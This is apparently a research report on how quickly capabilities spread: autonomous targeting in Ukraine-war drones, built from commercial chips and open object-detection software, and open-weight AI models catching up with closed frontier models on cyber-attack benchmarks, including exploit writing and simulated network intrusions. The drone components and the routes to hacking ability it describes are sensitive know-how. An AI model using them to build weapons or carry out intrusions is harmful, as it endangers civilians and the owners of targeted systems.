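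These observations come from different months, which weakens the case. The drones that attacked in May probably had modems, so a person might have been involved. The later drones had no modem and so could not have had a remote pilot, but we can't infer from this how well they choose targets. Much of the evidence also comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in publicising Russian recklessness. Bondar acknowledges that one claim, that the drones recognise each other by wing markings, is an inference. Still, nobody has offered a good explanation of why Russia would remove the modem from a drone that needed a pilot.

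Steckler wrote in August 2026 that all unmanned systems still needed at least one human pilot. This contradicts Bondar, unless Steckler meant only the Ukrainian systems that the passage discusses. Both agree, though, that most drones in the war depend on their pilots. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 new pilots in 2025, which it is unlikely to have done if it had a reliable substitute for them.

Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, which also counts against Montgomery's expectation in 2020 that militaries would resist machines that perform all four functions. *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (Goncharuk, 2025) claims that both Russia and China are building machines that need no satellite navigation, data links or instructions. The V2U mostly supports the claim about Russia but is not evidence about China.

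### Tests in Sweden and Florida

In January 2026 a small drone at a snow-covered Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and bombed it. The vehicle was a test target, and the drone was a BAE Systems model running software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. People set the limits of the mission and started it, and a pilot stood by with a continuous link but did not intervene, which makes this a clear case of area search.

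The press covered the strike about eight months after it happened. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) described it on 19 September, and *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) followed two days later. According to InternetUA, BAE's own press release about the event did not mention the strike. Dating the demonstration from press coverage would therefore place it about eight months too late, although guests at the event, which involved about 20 companies, may have known at once.

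Scaleout's history suggests that the war in Ukraine mattered more to the company than any earlier demonstration. According to Pixel Magazine, it came out of Uppsala University in 2018 to put machine learning into trucks and commercial fleets, and turned to defence after Russia's invasion in 2022. Going from that decision to a drone that chose and hit its own target took about four years.

Another company, Auterion, tested a different way of saving labour that same month. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) reports that one operator in Florida directed three drones against three targets at once, which Auterion calls a global first. One person did the work of three pilots, but the claim doesn't depend on the drones choosing their own targets.

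Company demonstrations can mislead. Kronshtadt, the Russian maker of the Orion, began promoting drone swarms in 2021 and presented an aircraft that would command up to ten smaller drones. Bondar found no evidence that anyone has fielded such a swarm, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The 2021 presentation is therefore a poor starting point for measuring a rival's lag, because it was a sales pitch.

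### Racing drones and dogfights

Academic research has produced better-documented milestones in flying than in targeting. In August 2023 *Nature* published a paper by researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel whose drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift used only its onboard camera, sensors and computer. In April 2025, 20 months later, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. That gap is a poor measure of how quickly others copy research, because the Delft team had won a championship for autonomous drones in 2019 and was already working on the problem. Both drones raced on a known course, so neither had to work out where to go or pick out a target.

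Air combat followed a similar course. In August 2020 an AI agent from the American company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The US Air Force first flew AI agents in a modified F-16 in December 2022 and flew one against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, a test it disclosed the following April. Felstead (2026) reports in *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* that the Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown its own agents on its Gripen E fighter since 2025.

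| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats an F-16 pilot in simulation, August 2020 | Saab flies its own agents, 2025 | About 5 years |
| AI first flies the modified F-16, December 2022 | Same | 2 to 3 years |
| US discloses the dogfight, April 2024 | Same | Under 2 years |

Saab probably started work on the software before it could have heard about the real dogfight, because it would have needed time to develop and approve it before 2025. The shortest lag in the table is therefore the least likely to measure the effect of a demonstration.

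### Parts that anyone can buy

Autonomous drones rely heavily on commercial products and published research. Bondar reports that the V2U drone contains a Jetson, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for running AI on robots and other machines outside data centres. The drone reportedly uses a version of YOLO, a family of freely available programs that detect objects in images. The original YOLO paper appeared in 2015, and the version in the V2U came out in 2020, about five years before the drone. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, announced in 2020 that he had stopped working on computer vision, partly because of its military uses, but others continued to develop YOLO.

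The software that keeps drones stable and on their routes is often free too. Hobbyists started the autopilot ArduPilot in the late 2000s, and Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian air bases in June 2025 used it. Lorenz Meier began another, PX4, as a student in Zurich and later co-founded Auterion, the company behind the Florida test. A military can also start with a civilian drone. Steckler puts Chinese companies' share of the civilian market at more than 80 per cent worldwide and 90 per cent in the United States.

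Bondar examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones that Ukraine had recovered. American companies made 69 per cent of the memory, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors, the largest share of any country in each category. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 per cent of all the components. Most of the components were ordinary commercial electronics. They were classified by where the brand has its headquarters, so the figures do not show that any American company sold to Russia. Steckler says that Russia gets its Jetsons through grey-market suppliers.

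Export controls therefore haven't kept the chips out of Russian drones, though they may have made them scarcer or more expensive. An army needs far fewer chips for its drones than an AI company needs to train a model, and small, cheap computers with many legitimate buyers are easy to resell. Drone makers also depend on Chinese components. One manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive" because American rules keep those components out of weapons.

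Suitable training data is much harder to buy. A vision program trained on photographs of city streets needs examples of military vehicles under nets, in smoke and from above. Ukraine has collected more than six million labelled detections from the battlefield. On 25 September 2026 Britain opened that collection to up to twelve British companies that want to build AI for drone swarms, according to Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms* (2026). These companies can skip years of collecting data in combat, a shortcut that Scaleout and the makers of the racing drones could not offer them. Data sharing between allies may shorten the lag to a working system more than any published paper does.

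### What the citations show

In *Civil-Military Knowledge Flows and the Diffusion of UAV Technologies* (2026), Miwa and Sumikura try to measure how much military drone research draws on civilian work. They collected 182,291 drone publications from 2001 to 2025 and used keywords to label 23,024 as military, 57,720 as civilian and 332 as explicitly dual-use, leaving about 100,000 without a clear label. They then counted how often military papers cited civilian ones and vice versa.

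Citations from military papers to civilian papers rose sharply from the late 2010s and reached 91,642. Citations from civilian papers to military papers grew less consistently and varied by country. In most countries, the ratio of military to civilian papers has fallen since 2001. Ukraine is an exception, as its research leaned towards security from the mid-2000s.

The study compared these trends with the CNAS data on drone transfers, looking for years when the average level changed abruptly, and found two. In 2012, the combined share of China and Turkey among suppliers of armed drones and loitering munitions rose from near zero to an average of 52 per cent. In 2018, the number of transfers rose from an average of 2.7 a year to 24.8.

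Miwa and Sumikura interpret this as new suppliers appearing first and buyers following, while military developers absorbed more and more civilian research. They make no causal claim, and they are right not to, because the rise in citations came after China and Turkey entered the market and so can't explain their entry. Citations of civilian papers would also have risen simply because there were more of them to cite. A better test would compare the rise in citations with the rise expected from the growth in papers alone.

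When CNAS had no order date for a transfer, the study used the delivery date, then the date the deal was identified, completed or cancelled, and finally the date a country first showed interest. Some of the 24.8 transfers a year may therefore be deals in which no drone was delivered. The data also cover armed drones of every kind, most of which depend on a human pilot. The study is fairly good evidence that military drone research relies on civilian research, but it does not measure how fast autonomous targeting spreads.

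### GovAI's forecast

Target-holding needs little computing power, so it fits on a $300 module. Whole-mission autonomy is much harder, because the machine has to understand an unfamiliar scene and decide what to do. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, might eventually supply that ability. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, examines when drones could carry such models.

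A more capable model needs more memory and computing power, so a drone running it has to carry a heavier, more expensive chip that drains its battery faster. The model can instead run on a computer elsewhere, but then the drone needs a link that an enemy can jam. A smaller model needs no link and responds quickly, but performs poorly on complicated decisions.

Experiments with small computers show how steep this trade-off is. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that interpret images and help a drone navigate. A model with 11 billion parameters completed every mission when it ran in the cloud. On a small graphics chip of the sort a drone might use, it ran short of memory and averaged 31.4 seconds per answer. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover about 470 metres in that time. A compressed model with 1.8 billion parameters completed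 80 per cent of missions on the small hardware.

Power is a large part of the problem. According to *Cloud to Edge* (2026), small computers for this work draw 5 to 25 watts, while a single data-centre chip can draw 300 to 380 watts or more. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested 24 configurations of small models that choose a drone's next action from a short list. Running them on a small board raised practical obstacles besides fitting the model in memory.

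GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's frontier models can fit on most drones, if hardware constraints and the trend towards more efficient models continue. Counting from 2026, that is 2027 to 2029 at the earliest. The estimate covers only whether a drone can physically carry the model. GovAI gives no date for when such a model would also respond fast enough or perform well at flying and fighting. Models would fit on drones sooner if their efficiency improved faster than it has so far.

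GovAI expects militaries to field less reliable systems sooner where mistakes matter less, such as in unarmed missions or in places without civilians or friendly troops. It expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft and on drones that rely on computers located elsewhere, while cheap mass-produced drones get narrower abilities.

*Computing on the Fly* (2026), from a workshop on drone computing, is more optimistic and reports that commercially available drones can now reliably carry out missions involving complex computation, sensing and communication. The two assessments are compatible because the workshop concerned non-military uses, where drones can often use outside computers and don't face jamming, which is much of what makes the military problem hard.

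GovAI also considers who would benefit. The United States has an advantage in chips because Nvidia's Jetsons are the most widely used, but Russia and China use them too. Leading American AI companies keep their models' parameters private, restrict military uses, and put little effort into models that run outside data centres. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the US military might have to choose between a Chinese model and an inferior American one. Bondar reports that Russia adapts Western and Chinese open-weight models instead of trying to build its own frontier models. How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier therefore matters to drone warfare as well.

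### Eight bottlenecks in the US military

Even when a drone can run good enough software, an army still has to buy it, trust it and learn to use it. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, identifies eight bottlenecks that slow this process in the United States.

| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small computers do about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions |
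| Cultural inertia | The Army began pairing helicopters with an ageing drone in 2014 and kept at it until 2025, although units were leaving the drones behind |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone |
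| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned naval helicopter first flew in 2013 and was not ready for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

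Replicator began in 2023 with a deadline of 18 to 24 months. Most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Two officials told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause. The programme had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft.

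Steckler thinks that a total war against a country such as China would lower most of these barriers. Urgency could speed up approvals and change officers' minds, but it could not quickly build factories or teach a whole army a new way of fighting. Ukraine cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks, partly because the drones are cheap enough to abandon if they fail.

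LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, suggests that the barriers are not fixed even in the United States. Its maker, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. But LUCAS was unusually easy to field because it copied a proven design and forces could fire it much like a missile.

The eight bottlenecks closely match Horowitz's theory that adopting a weapon takes organisational change as well as money, but they don't test it independently because Steckler started from that theory. The paper also doesn't estimate how much delay each bottleneck causes. Russia's experience gives the theory some outside support. Its army was unprepared for drone warfare in 2022, and volunteer groups such as Project Archangel set up drone schools, with centres in about 20 cities. The defence ministry copied the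 model in August 2024 with a unit called Rubicon, which fights and trains others, and established a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2025. Russia took about three years to turn improvised training into a permanent organisation, even during a major war.

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological. That describes target-holding well, since the technology is old, cheap and already common on both sides in Ukraine, but it fits whole-mission autonomy less well. GovAI's findings suggest that even an army with perfect procurement could not yet buy a small drone that makes decisions as well as a good pilot. Steckler works at GovAI, so the two papers' agreement about the technical limits is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated authors would be.

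### Armed groups and criminals

Armed groups face few of the eight bottlenecks because they have no procurement rules, testing offices or lawyers, and they can buy ordinary drones in a shop. China's DJI launched the Phantom, the quadcopter that made camera drones popular, in January 2013. By early 2017, Islamic State fighters in Mosul were dropping small bombs from commercial quadcopters. The first American drone strike had taken place more than 15 years earlier, so the availability of a cheap consumer product mattered more to Islamic State than that demonstration.

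Criminals also adopted armed drones quickly. Mexican police seized a drone carrying explosives from suspected gang members in October 2017, and by 2021 cartels were attacking police with drones. In September 2026 the Police Executive Research Forum, an American organisation of police leaders, titled its report on the threat from drones *A Clear and Present Danger*.

It is often unclear who is behind an attack. In early August 2026, German authorities defused a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport. Lee (2026), in *Technological Sophistication of Drones and Required Interoperability*, reports that security officials suspected Russian military intelligence of helping to plan the attempted attack. A state that uses ordinary drones and hired helpers can look like a criminal gang, so counts of attacks by armed groups may include some by governments.

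There is no good public evidence that an armed group or criminal gang has used a drone that chose its own target. The known cases mostly involve people flying commercial drones by remote control. Target-holding could reach these groups sooner than autonomous target selection, because the parts are cheap and openly sold. It is less certain that they would use it, since police forces and civilians rarely have jammers as strong as those in Ukraine, and ordinary remote-controlled drones work well enough against weaker defenses.

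Autonomy could still matter a great deal to these groups, because it replaces skill. Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months of training to be even minimally effective, and one analyst cited by Steckler credits the pilot with at least 80 per cent of a mission's success. Russia and Ukraine have built schools to teach this tacit knowledge, but a small group usually can't, so it would gain more than an army from software that does part of the pilot's job. The earliest such use may be hard to date, since the group would have little reason to explain how it aimed the drone.

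## How soon do others match an AI capability that one laboratory has shown?

Catching up is easier to date in AI models than in drones, because developers announce their releases and outsiders can run the same test on every model. The best-studied early case is GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text and can then write it) that OpenAI published in May 2020. Ben Cottier traced GPT-3 and eight similar models up to late 2022 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*.

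| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind finishes a better model, Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months |
| Same | DeepMind publishes Gopher, December 2021 | 19 months |
| Same | Meta releases OPT-175B, a replica of GPT-3, to approved researchers, May 2022 | 23 months |
| Same | Anyone can download a clearly better model | More than 29 months |

The seven-month figure is a poor measure of how fast others can copy a published model. DeepMind staff had already begun building larger language models, and Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, recalled that GPT-3 added an organisational push to that work. DeepMind then withheld Gopher for a year, so until December 2021 outsiders had no published evidence that DeepMind had overtaken OpenAI.

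Meta released a deliberate copy 23 months after the original, and it performed about as well. The only other open attempt that Cottier knew of, by the volunteer group EleutherAI, had not succeeded. Companies had built nine comparable models before Meta's, but none had made the parameters widely available. The public therefore waited about two years mainly because the companies able to build such a model chose not to release it openly.

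### Compute as the brake, publicity as the accelerator

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was compute, the computing power needed to train a model. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million two years later. Part of the drop came from newer chips that were up to six times as efficient. A typical project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a plausible range of 3 to 81 times.

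Expertise came next, and money could partly replace it. Cottier estimated that with $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because a team with that budget would have had to get nearly everything right first time. With $10 million, about four people with two years' experience of training large models could have done it, since they could afford mistakes. He was 85 per cent confident that in the two years after GPT-3 appeared, nobody built a comparable model without the involvement of a company that had more than $10 million and did machine-learning research.

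Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did the most to speed up other labs. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, and lacked only the conviction that very large models would be so useful. Excitement rose sharply only after people began posting examples of GPT-3's writing on Twitter, some time after the paper came out, so public use of the model mattered more than the paper.

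Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published, about six months would have passed before anyone else developed a model as good as GPT-3 or found the research results behind it. His range was 1 to 18 months, so the effect of publishing could have been trivial or large.

Followers also had help from third parties. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free computing, and French research agencies gave €3 million of computing to BLOOM, another open model of GPT-3's size. OpenAI never released the programs it had used to spread GPT-3's training across many chips, but the chip maker Nvidia published its own free software for this, Megatron-LM, which Meta used.

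When a laboratory keeps its model private, others still publish datasets, smaller models, software and details of their methods, and each of these leaves a follower with less to work out. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. DeepMind, for example, found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on, which cut the compute needed to equal GPT-3 by a factor of about three. Such cascades limit how much one laboratory can slow others by keeping its work secret.

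### How far behind are open-weight models now?

Most current measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) reports that open-weight models took an average of 3.5 months to match each score reached by the best closed model, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied far more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

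Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the same index but a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and measured how long ago the closed frontier had become clearly better than it. The lag averaged four months when they counted scores too close to separate statistically as ties, and six months when they did not. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because changing the rule for close scores has a larger effect.

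*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers only cyber skills. It matches each new open-weight model to the earlier closed model it most resembles. In July 2026 the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to attack a system.

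Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A separate 2026 analysis covered 17 benchmarks (standard tests), nine with public questions and eight with private ones. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open-weight model did.

| Measured by | Skill | Period or date | Lag |
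|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | General, public questions | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Same | General, private questions | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
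| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures disagree

The largest difference in the table is between public and private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on text that happens to include the answers, and the gap suggests that makers of open-weight models do this more than makers of closed models. According to the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag on real work is probably longer still, since even private tests tend to contain the kinds of problem that developers practise on.

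Tests with private questions may overstate the lag, however. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. Closed developers may also have had some exposure to the questions on two of the private tests, which would exaggerate the gap further. For these reasons, the lag is probably shorter than eight to ten months, though it is probably longer than four.

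The choice of starting date matters nearly as much. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's general index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind if we count from the release of GPT-5, the closed model it had caught up with, but five months behind if we count from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the closed model that had passed its level. AISI counts the first way and Epoch's 2026 method uses the second, so AISI would tend to report a longer lag for the same models.

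A second effect works in the other direction, because the gap is smallest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows by a day each day until the next one. AISI measures the gap at release, while Edwards and Emberson average it over every day. These effects help explain why studies disagree even about whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has widened since. AISI found that the gap narrowed, but it based this on two new models and on cyber skills alone.

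All these figures also probably understate how long a capability exists before outsiders have it. They count from a closed model's release, but the company may have used the model internally for months. Edwards and Emberson note that leading companies sometimes never release their best models, for safety or commercial reasons, and a model that outsiders cannot test gets no score. If a company uses a closed model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after the release, the true lag is ten months, or a little less if the open-weight developer also held its model back. Gopher went undisclosed for a year, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, so the unmeasured part of the lag can be longer than the measured part.

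### Whole attacks are harder to match than single tasks

For autonomy, the lag that matters is on long tasks that a model must plan and carry out alone. AISI tested models on these and on single tasks that each exercise one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. The 70 single tasks range from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for experts with ten years' experience, and models got five attempts at each. The long tasks are "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into step by step. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

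Each model made ten attempts at the network, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The table compares the two leading open-weight models of the time with earlier closed models from Anthropic.

| Open-weight model | Lag on single tasks | Lag on the simulated network | Cost of a full network attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months (matches Opus 4.6) | Just under 7 months (matches Opus 4.5) | About $46 |
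| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months (matches Opus 4.5) | More than 7 months (falls below Sonnet 4.5) | $1.19 |

A full attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, enough for an attacker to run DeepSeek's model about 70 times. Extra attempts help most on single tasks, where a model that sometimes succeeds will eventually solve the task. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Extra attempts would help less on the network if they all stall at the same step. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck.

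AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the single-task result because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. If models are losing track of long plans, that would imply a longer lag in other kinds of autonomous work too. The tests probably understate the open-weight models' abilities slightly, since AISI made no special effort to elicit their best performance. But the simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company.

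AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI agreed with AISI that the model probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but judged it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps in AI cyber ability since it began testing in 2023, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is far too short a time to train a model in response, so GPT-5.5 must already have been well into development. By July, four closed models that anyone could pay to use had completed "The Last Ones".

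Open-weight models took longer. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and later published its parameters. The two governments' joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the model completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, so it may be the first open-weight model to carry out the whole attack alone. If one success counts as a match, the lag from Mythos Preview's announcement was a little over three months.

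That is a generous standard. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the network in six of ten attempts and a harder one, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. If the two models were equally good, a gap as large as Kimi K3's one success against six would occur by chance only about once in 35 times. Other results also put Kimi K3 well behind. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

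GLM-5.3 is the stronger candidate for a downloadable model that matches Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and released its parameters after two weeks of safety checks with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on open models and says he is not a cyber expert, argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that by all measures GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold that Mythos Preview set. If he is right, a downloadable equivalent became available just under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

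Epoch's index may contradict him. Lee and Barry put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If they were counting from its August launch, that means January or February, when no public model was close to Mythos Preview. If they were counting from the October publication, it means mid-March to mid-April, which includes the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So the index rules out a match if the lag is counted from the launch, but leaves the question open if it is counted from publication.

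Epoch AI's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to write working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim had only to visit a web page. The researchers worked from the code of security fixes, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, publishes before users receive the update. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so the result doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 could find unknown flaws as well as Mythos Preview can.

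By 25 November 2026, AISI had published no cyber comparison of an open-weight model newer than Kimi K3. The evidence by early December suggests that Kimi K3 had not matched Mythos Preview, and that GLM-5.3 had come close but probably not equalled it in all areas. If GLM-5.3 had not equalled it, the lag was already eight months and growing, longer than most of the lags measured before the April jump.

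### Training, distilling, reading and stealing

One way for followers to reach the same capability is to train a model independently, which still takes a lot of compute but far less than the leader spent. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored within two points of GPT-5 on the general index. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and Kimi K2.5 may owe some of its score to tuning for public tests, but the gap is large enough that some of the saving is probably real. Similarly, Meta's final training run cost about a seventh of GPT-3's.

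Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, probably explains part of followers' large savings. A follower can collect those answers with ordinary customer access, and training on them gives its model skills that the stronger model's owner spent heavily to develop. The owner can ban accounts that seem to be collecting answers, but a follower can spread its questions over many accounts or buy access through intermediaries.

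Distillation can transfer only the abilities that appear in the stronger model's outputs. American companies put safeguards on their public models that block much cyber work, so a lab distilling from those models would collect few good examples of exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on exploits. If so, safeguards built to stop hackers also slow the spread of hacking ability to rival models. But Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, may instead have put less work into security, and the test scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

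A company can also make rapid progress by improving a model it already has, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text, when developers improve it with worked examples and graded practice. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months. Compute, the main constraint on copying GPT-3, probably matters less for post-training than for building a base model, but a company needs a good base model first. The practice material could have come from distillation, from Z.ai's own exercises or from both.

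Published research supports every other route, as the diffusion cascade did for GPT-3. Theft has left the least evidence. Cottier set it aside because it did not seem to have contributed to the spread of models like GPT-3, but a successful thief has no reason to announce it. Ord estimates that a secure laboratory's key ideas would leak within two months to two years, a range that overlaps almost entirely with the measured lags of open-weight models. A criminal who can wait therefore gains only months by stealing, but those months might matter a great deal to a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

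Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the routes to a capability as running in parallel, so an actor gets the capability when the first route succeeds. If each route has a constant hazard rate, the rates add up. For example, a group that would succeed by independent training at a rate of 0.5 a year, and by distillation at the same rate, would wait one year on average, and blocking distillation would double that. If rivals also released usable open-weight models at a rate of two a year, the average wait would be four months, and blocking distillation would lengthen it only to about five.

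The sum treats the routes as independent, but they are not. Many rivals that release open-weight models may themselves depend on distillation, so blocking it could also slow their releases and protect the leader for longer than the example implies.

### From a download to a working system

Anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run it. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, they would take up 2,800 gigabytes. The kind of data-centre chip that can run OpenAI's larger open-weight model holds 80 gigabytes, so storing Kimi K3 would take 35 such chips, with no memory left for running it. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would need four. Stronger compression would reduce both numbers but lower the quality of the models' output somewhat.

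Commey separates the date when an actor can get a model's parameters from the date when it can use them, and cites Kimi K3 as a release where the second date comes later. For a large company or an intelligence agency, the two dates may be days apart. A small criminal group would have to rent chips or pay another company to run the model, and both create records that investigators could follow. The group could instead use GLM-5.3, which is much easier to run and may be better at hacking.

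Running a model has long been far cheaper than developing one. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that one very good computer science graduate could set up BLOOM in three months, after which it could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 of rented computing. Even the largest use of such a model that seemed practical would have cost about a fifth as much as developing it. Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of people could run one independently, while only a few companies could build one. The first release of a model's parameters therefore widens access much more than another company training a similar model and keeping it private.

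The last step is a model that fits on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models for a consumer graphics card trailed frontier models by a year or less. Such a model needs no rented chips and leaves no records with a hosting company, so it matters a great deal to police when home computers can run a capable hacking model. However, Epoch measured general ability rather than hacking in particular. Long attacks also demand more of the hardware. AISI allowed its models up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt, which a home computer would take much longer than a data centre to process.

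## Can the past records be turned into a forecast?

Past records can support a rough forecast, provided the forecaster separates three periods that a single lag figure combines: learning that a capability works and deciding to get it, acquiring it, and fielding it. Because the periods are consecutive, the average total lag is the sum of their averages.

Different factors lengthen each period. After 1945, most of the delay in the spread of the atomic bomb came before governments had started a project, so a forecast based only on engineering would have missed it. Buyers often acquired armed drones quickly, and some of the delay came later, while they trained crews and built bases.

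The periods sometimes overlap, which makes the total shorter than their sum. For example, an army can train crews before its first drone arrives. Commey's general rule is that durations add when tasks have to follow one another, but when an actor can work on several requirements at once, the slowest one determines the completion date.

### When several routes are open

Acquisition needs different arithmetic, because a follower needs only one of its routes to work. A route that takes 24 months on average has a constant rate of 1/24, or about a 4 per cent chance of success each month. As in Commey's model, the rates of independent routes add, and the average wait is one divided by their sum:

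average total time = learning + 1 ÷ (rate 1 + rate 2 + rate 3 + …) + fielding

Here is an example with invented numbers. A government sees a public demonstration and decides at once to get the same weapon, so learning takes no time. Copying the weapon would take 24 months on average, buying one 18 months, and assembling one from openly available parts 12 months. The monthly rates are 1/24, 1/18 and 1/12, which sum to 13/72, so the average time to acquisition is 72/13, or about 5.5 months. That is less than half the average for the fastest route alone, because any of the three might succeed early. Fielding then takes another 18 months.

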